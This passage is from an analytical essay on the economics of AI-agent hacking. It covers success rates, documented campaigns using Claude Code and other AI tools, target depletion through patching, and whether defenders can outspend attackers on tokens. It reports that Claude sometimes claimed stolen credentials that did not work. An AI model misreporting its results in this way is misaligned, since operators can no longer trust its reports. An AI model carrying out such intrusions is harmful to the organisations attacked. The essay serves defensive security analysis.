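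A success in the broader search still cost no more than $10, but every site in it had a flaw. If only one site in a hundred had one, and a run cost the same on the others, a success that cost $5 in the experiment would cost $500. The true figure would probably be higher, because an agent stops when it finds a flag and has no such reason to stop on a site without one. Wiz Research and Irregular accept that mass scanning "requires a different cost calculation".

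The tenth challenge shows another way failures can be correlated. Its solution was in the history of the company's public code on GitHub, outside the website, and no agent ever looked there. An attacker who sent the same agents to a thousand companies with that weakness would probably fail at all of them. The models are now about a year old or more, and the researchers expected later ones to improve at this, so the result is stronger evidence that such blind spots exist than that current agents have this one.

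### What real campaigns reveal

Investigators have described several campaigns in enough detail to count victims, but none of the accounts gives the figures needed to estimate *q* and *p*.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. If that means four, the group got into about 13% of its targets, but nobody has published how many attempts it made on each. The success rate per attempt would also be about 13% if the group tried each organisation once, but far lower if it tried each a hundred times.

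Anthropic also cut the campaign short by banning the accounts, so some of the apparent failures may only have been unfinished attacks. The agents' own records would be an unreliable measure of their success, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and the operators had to check its results.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much less skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. Companies use these devices as firewalls and for remote access. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet with only weak passwords protecting them, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the devices.

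AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that the attacker moved on to "softer targets" after meeting stronger defences. The attacker's notes record repeated failures inside victims' networks because services were patched, connections were closed or the planned attack didn't fit the software version. With hundreds of other networks available, moving on was probably an efficient choice as well as a sign of limited skill.

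AI helped to write the tools and plan the attacks, but ordinary scripts tried the passwords, so the 600 devices don't count as 600 successful agent runs. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so there were fewer victims than devices. AWS doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* mentions a log with 2,516 targets in 106 countries, but each of those attempts started from a configuration file already stolen from a device, so the success rate can't be calculated as 600 out of 2,516.

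Later cases leave similar gaps.

| Campaign | Targets | Known break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, state espionage | about 30 organisations | "a handful" |
| FortiGate, suspected criminal | not published | over 600 devices |
| Bissa scanner, criminal | millions of systems scanned | over 900 |
| GTG-10007, espionage | about 50 organisations | at least 3 |
| GTG-50029, one political activist | 42 organisations | at least 14 |

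The last two come from Anthropic's 2026 report. GTG-50029, an activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, got into a third of the listed targets. The list may include only organisations that seemed promising after a first look, which would inflate the success rate. The activist used stolen access to AI models, so the price of tokens did not limit the number of attempts.

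Older methods of attack can leave better records. SpyCloud examined a server from the 2026 FortiBleed campaign, where a program had generated about 1.17 billion combinations by pairing 320,777 machines with 3,639 sets of login details, though the attackers may not have tried them all. For campaigns run by agents, outsiders would need to know how many runs the agents made on each target and why each failed run failed.

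The known campaigns may not be typical either. AWS and The DFIR Report both learned so much because the attackers left their files on exposed servers, and Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. More careful attackers, or those who use open models on their own machines, could have quite different success rates.

### How the pool shrinks and refills

In the earlier example, only the attacker's own successes removed vulnerable targets, but patching removes them too. Suppose owners patch 20% of the remaining vulnerable targets after each pass. The second pass then yields 17 break-ins instead of 21, and the third 9 instead of 15. The attacker gets into at most about 68 of the 100 vulnerable targets, however long the campaign lasts. An attacker who completed every pass in one day, before any patching, would get into nearly all of them.

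A new patch can also help attackers for a while, because it draws attention to the flaw it repairs. Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws as one of the common methods of opportunistic criminals. The flaw exploited in the Bissa campaign has a 2025 catalogue number, and the operator was still collecting victims' files in April 2026.

Rival attackers also use up the pool of targets. In a talk on cybercrime, Herley says that independent attackers compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for each. If two attackers each get into 30% of 100 vulnerable targets, and their successes are independent, they reach 51 different victims between them, nine of whom are hit by both. The second attacker can still copy the data, but may find that a buyer already has it or that the victim has no money left for a ransom. But a rival's break-in can also make the next one easier. Sperisen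 and colleagues warn that agents may be able to exploit systems with little effort where the owner has only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

Some break-ins give the attacker more targets. Anthropic describes an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, who broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Counting this as one successful attack on one target would miss most of the harm.

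### Whether defenders can outspend attackers

Defenders can reduce the number of vulnerable targets by running the same agents on their own systems. They can read their own source code, and nobody will lock them out after a failure. Suppose each of the 1,000 organisations runs the agent five times and fixes whatever it finds. Only 17 of the 100 vulnerable targets would still be vulnerable, and an attacker's first pass would yield five break-ins instead of 30, or about one for every 200 attempts.

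Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, generalizes this into a rule that to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens looking for ways to attack it than attackers will. He compares this to proof of work in cryptocurrencies, where success depends on how much computation a participant buys. His evidence is AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. He puts the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten, and notes that the models were still making progress at the largest budget.

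Breunig concludes that developers will need a separate hardening phase after writing and reviewing code, in which agents look for flaws until the money runs out. He also concludes that widely used open-source software becomes more attractive, because the companies that depend on it can share the cost of securing it. He concedes that attackers will also spend more on such software because it is a more valuable target.

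The test doesn't fully support the rule, because AISI had built a route through The Last Ones. The results show that more tokens help an agent follow a route that exists, but not that more spending will keep turning up new flaws in a program whose owners have been repairing it.

Outspending the attacker may also not be enough. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each run has a 10% chance of finding any given one. The defender makes 30 runs and fixes everything they find, and then an attacker makes ten. Despite the defender spending three times as much, the attacker still has a 43% chance of finding at least one remaining flaw. If the defender makes 60 runs instead, that chance falls to about 2%. The ratio of spending needed depends on how many flaws there are and how hard they are to find, which nobody knows in advance.

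The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, raises a different objection. He argues that anyone who keeps computing will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but repeated runs of a model on the same code eventually exhaust the paths the model can explore, and from then on the limit is the model's intelligence. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. The flaw arises from a combination of several mistakes, and he says a weaker model could run forever without understanding how they fit together. When he tested weak models on it, they sometimes named one of the mistakes, but only because the code resembled a familiar kind of bug.

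This agrees with the evidence that some tasks stay unsolved after thousands of attempts, though antirez gives no number of runs. If he is right, early access to a better model matters more than a larger budget. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to makers of critical software first. That head start helped most where they could find and fix flaws, and get the fixes installed, before attackers had a comparable model.

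Any plan to win by spending on tokens is weakest at installation. A vendor can find and repair a flaw in a day, but the repair doesn't protect customers who never install the update. Abandoned products may have no vendor left to repair them. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. The FortiGate owners needed only better passwords, a second login step and a management page closed to the internet, none of which required a search for unknown flaws.

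If half of the 1,000 organisations run the agent five times and the other half do nothing, an attacker's first pass yields about 17 or 18 break-ins instead of 30. Fifteen of those 17 or 18 are at organisations that did nothing.
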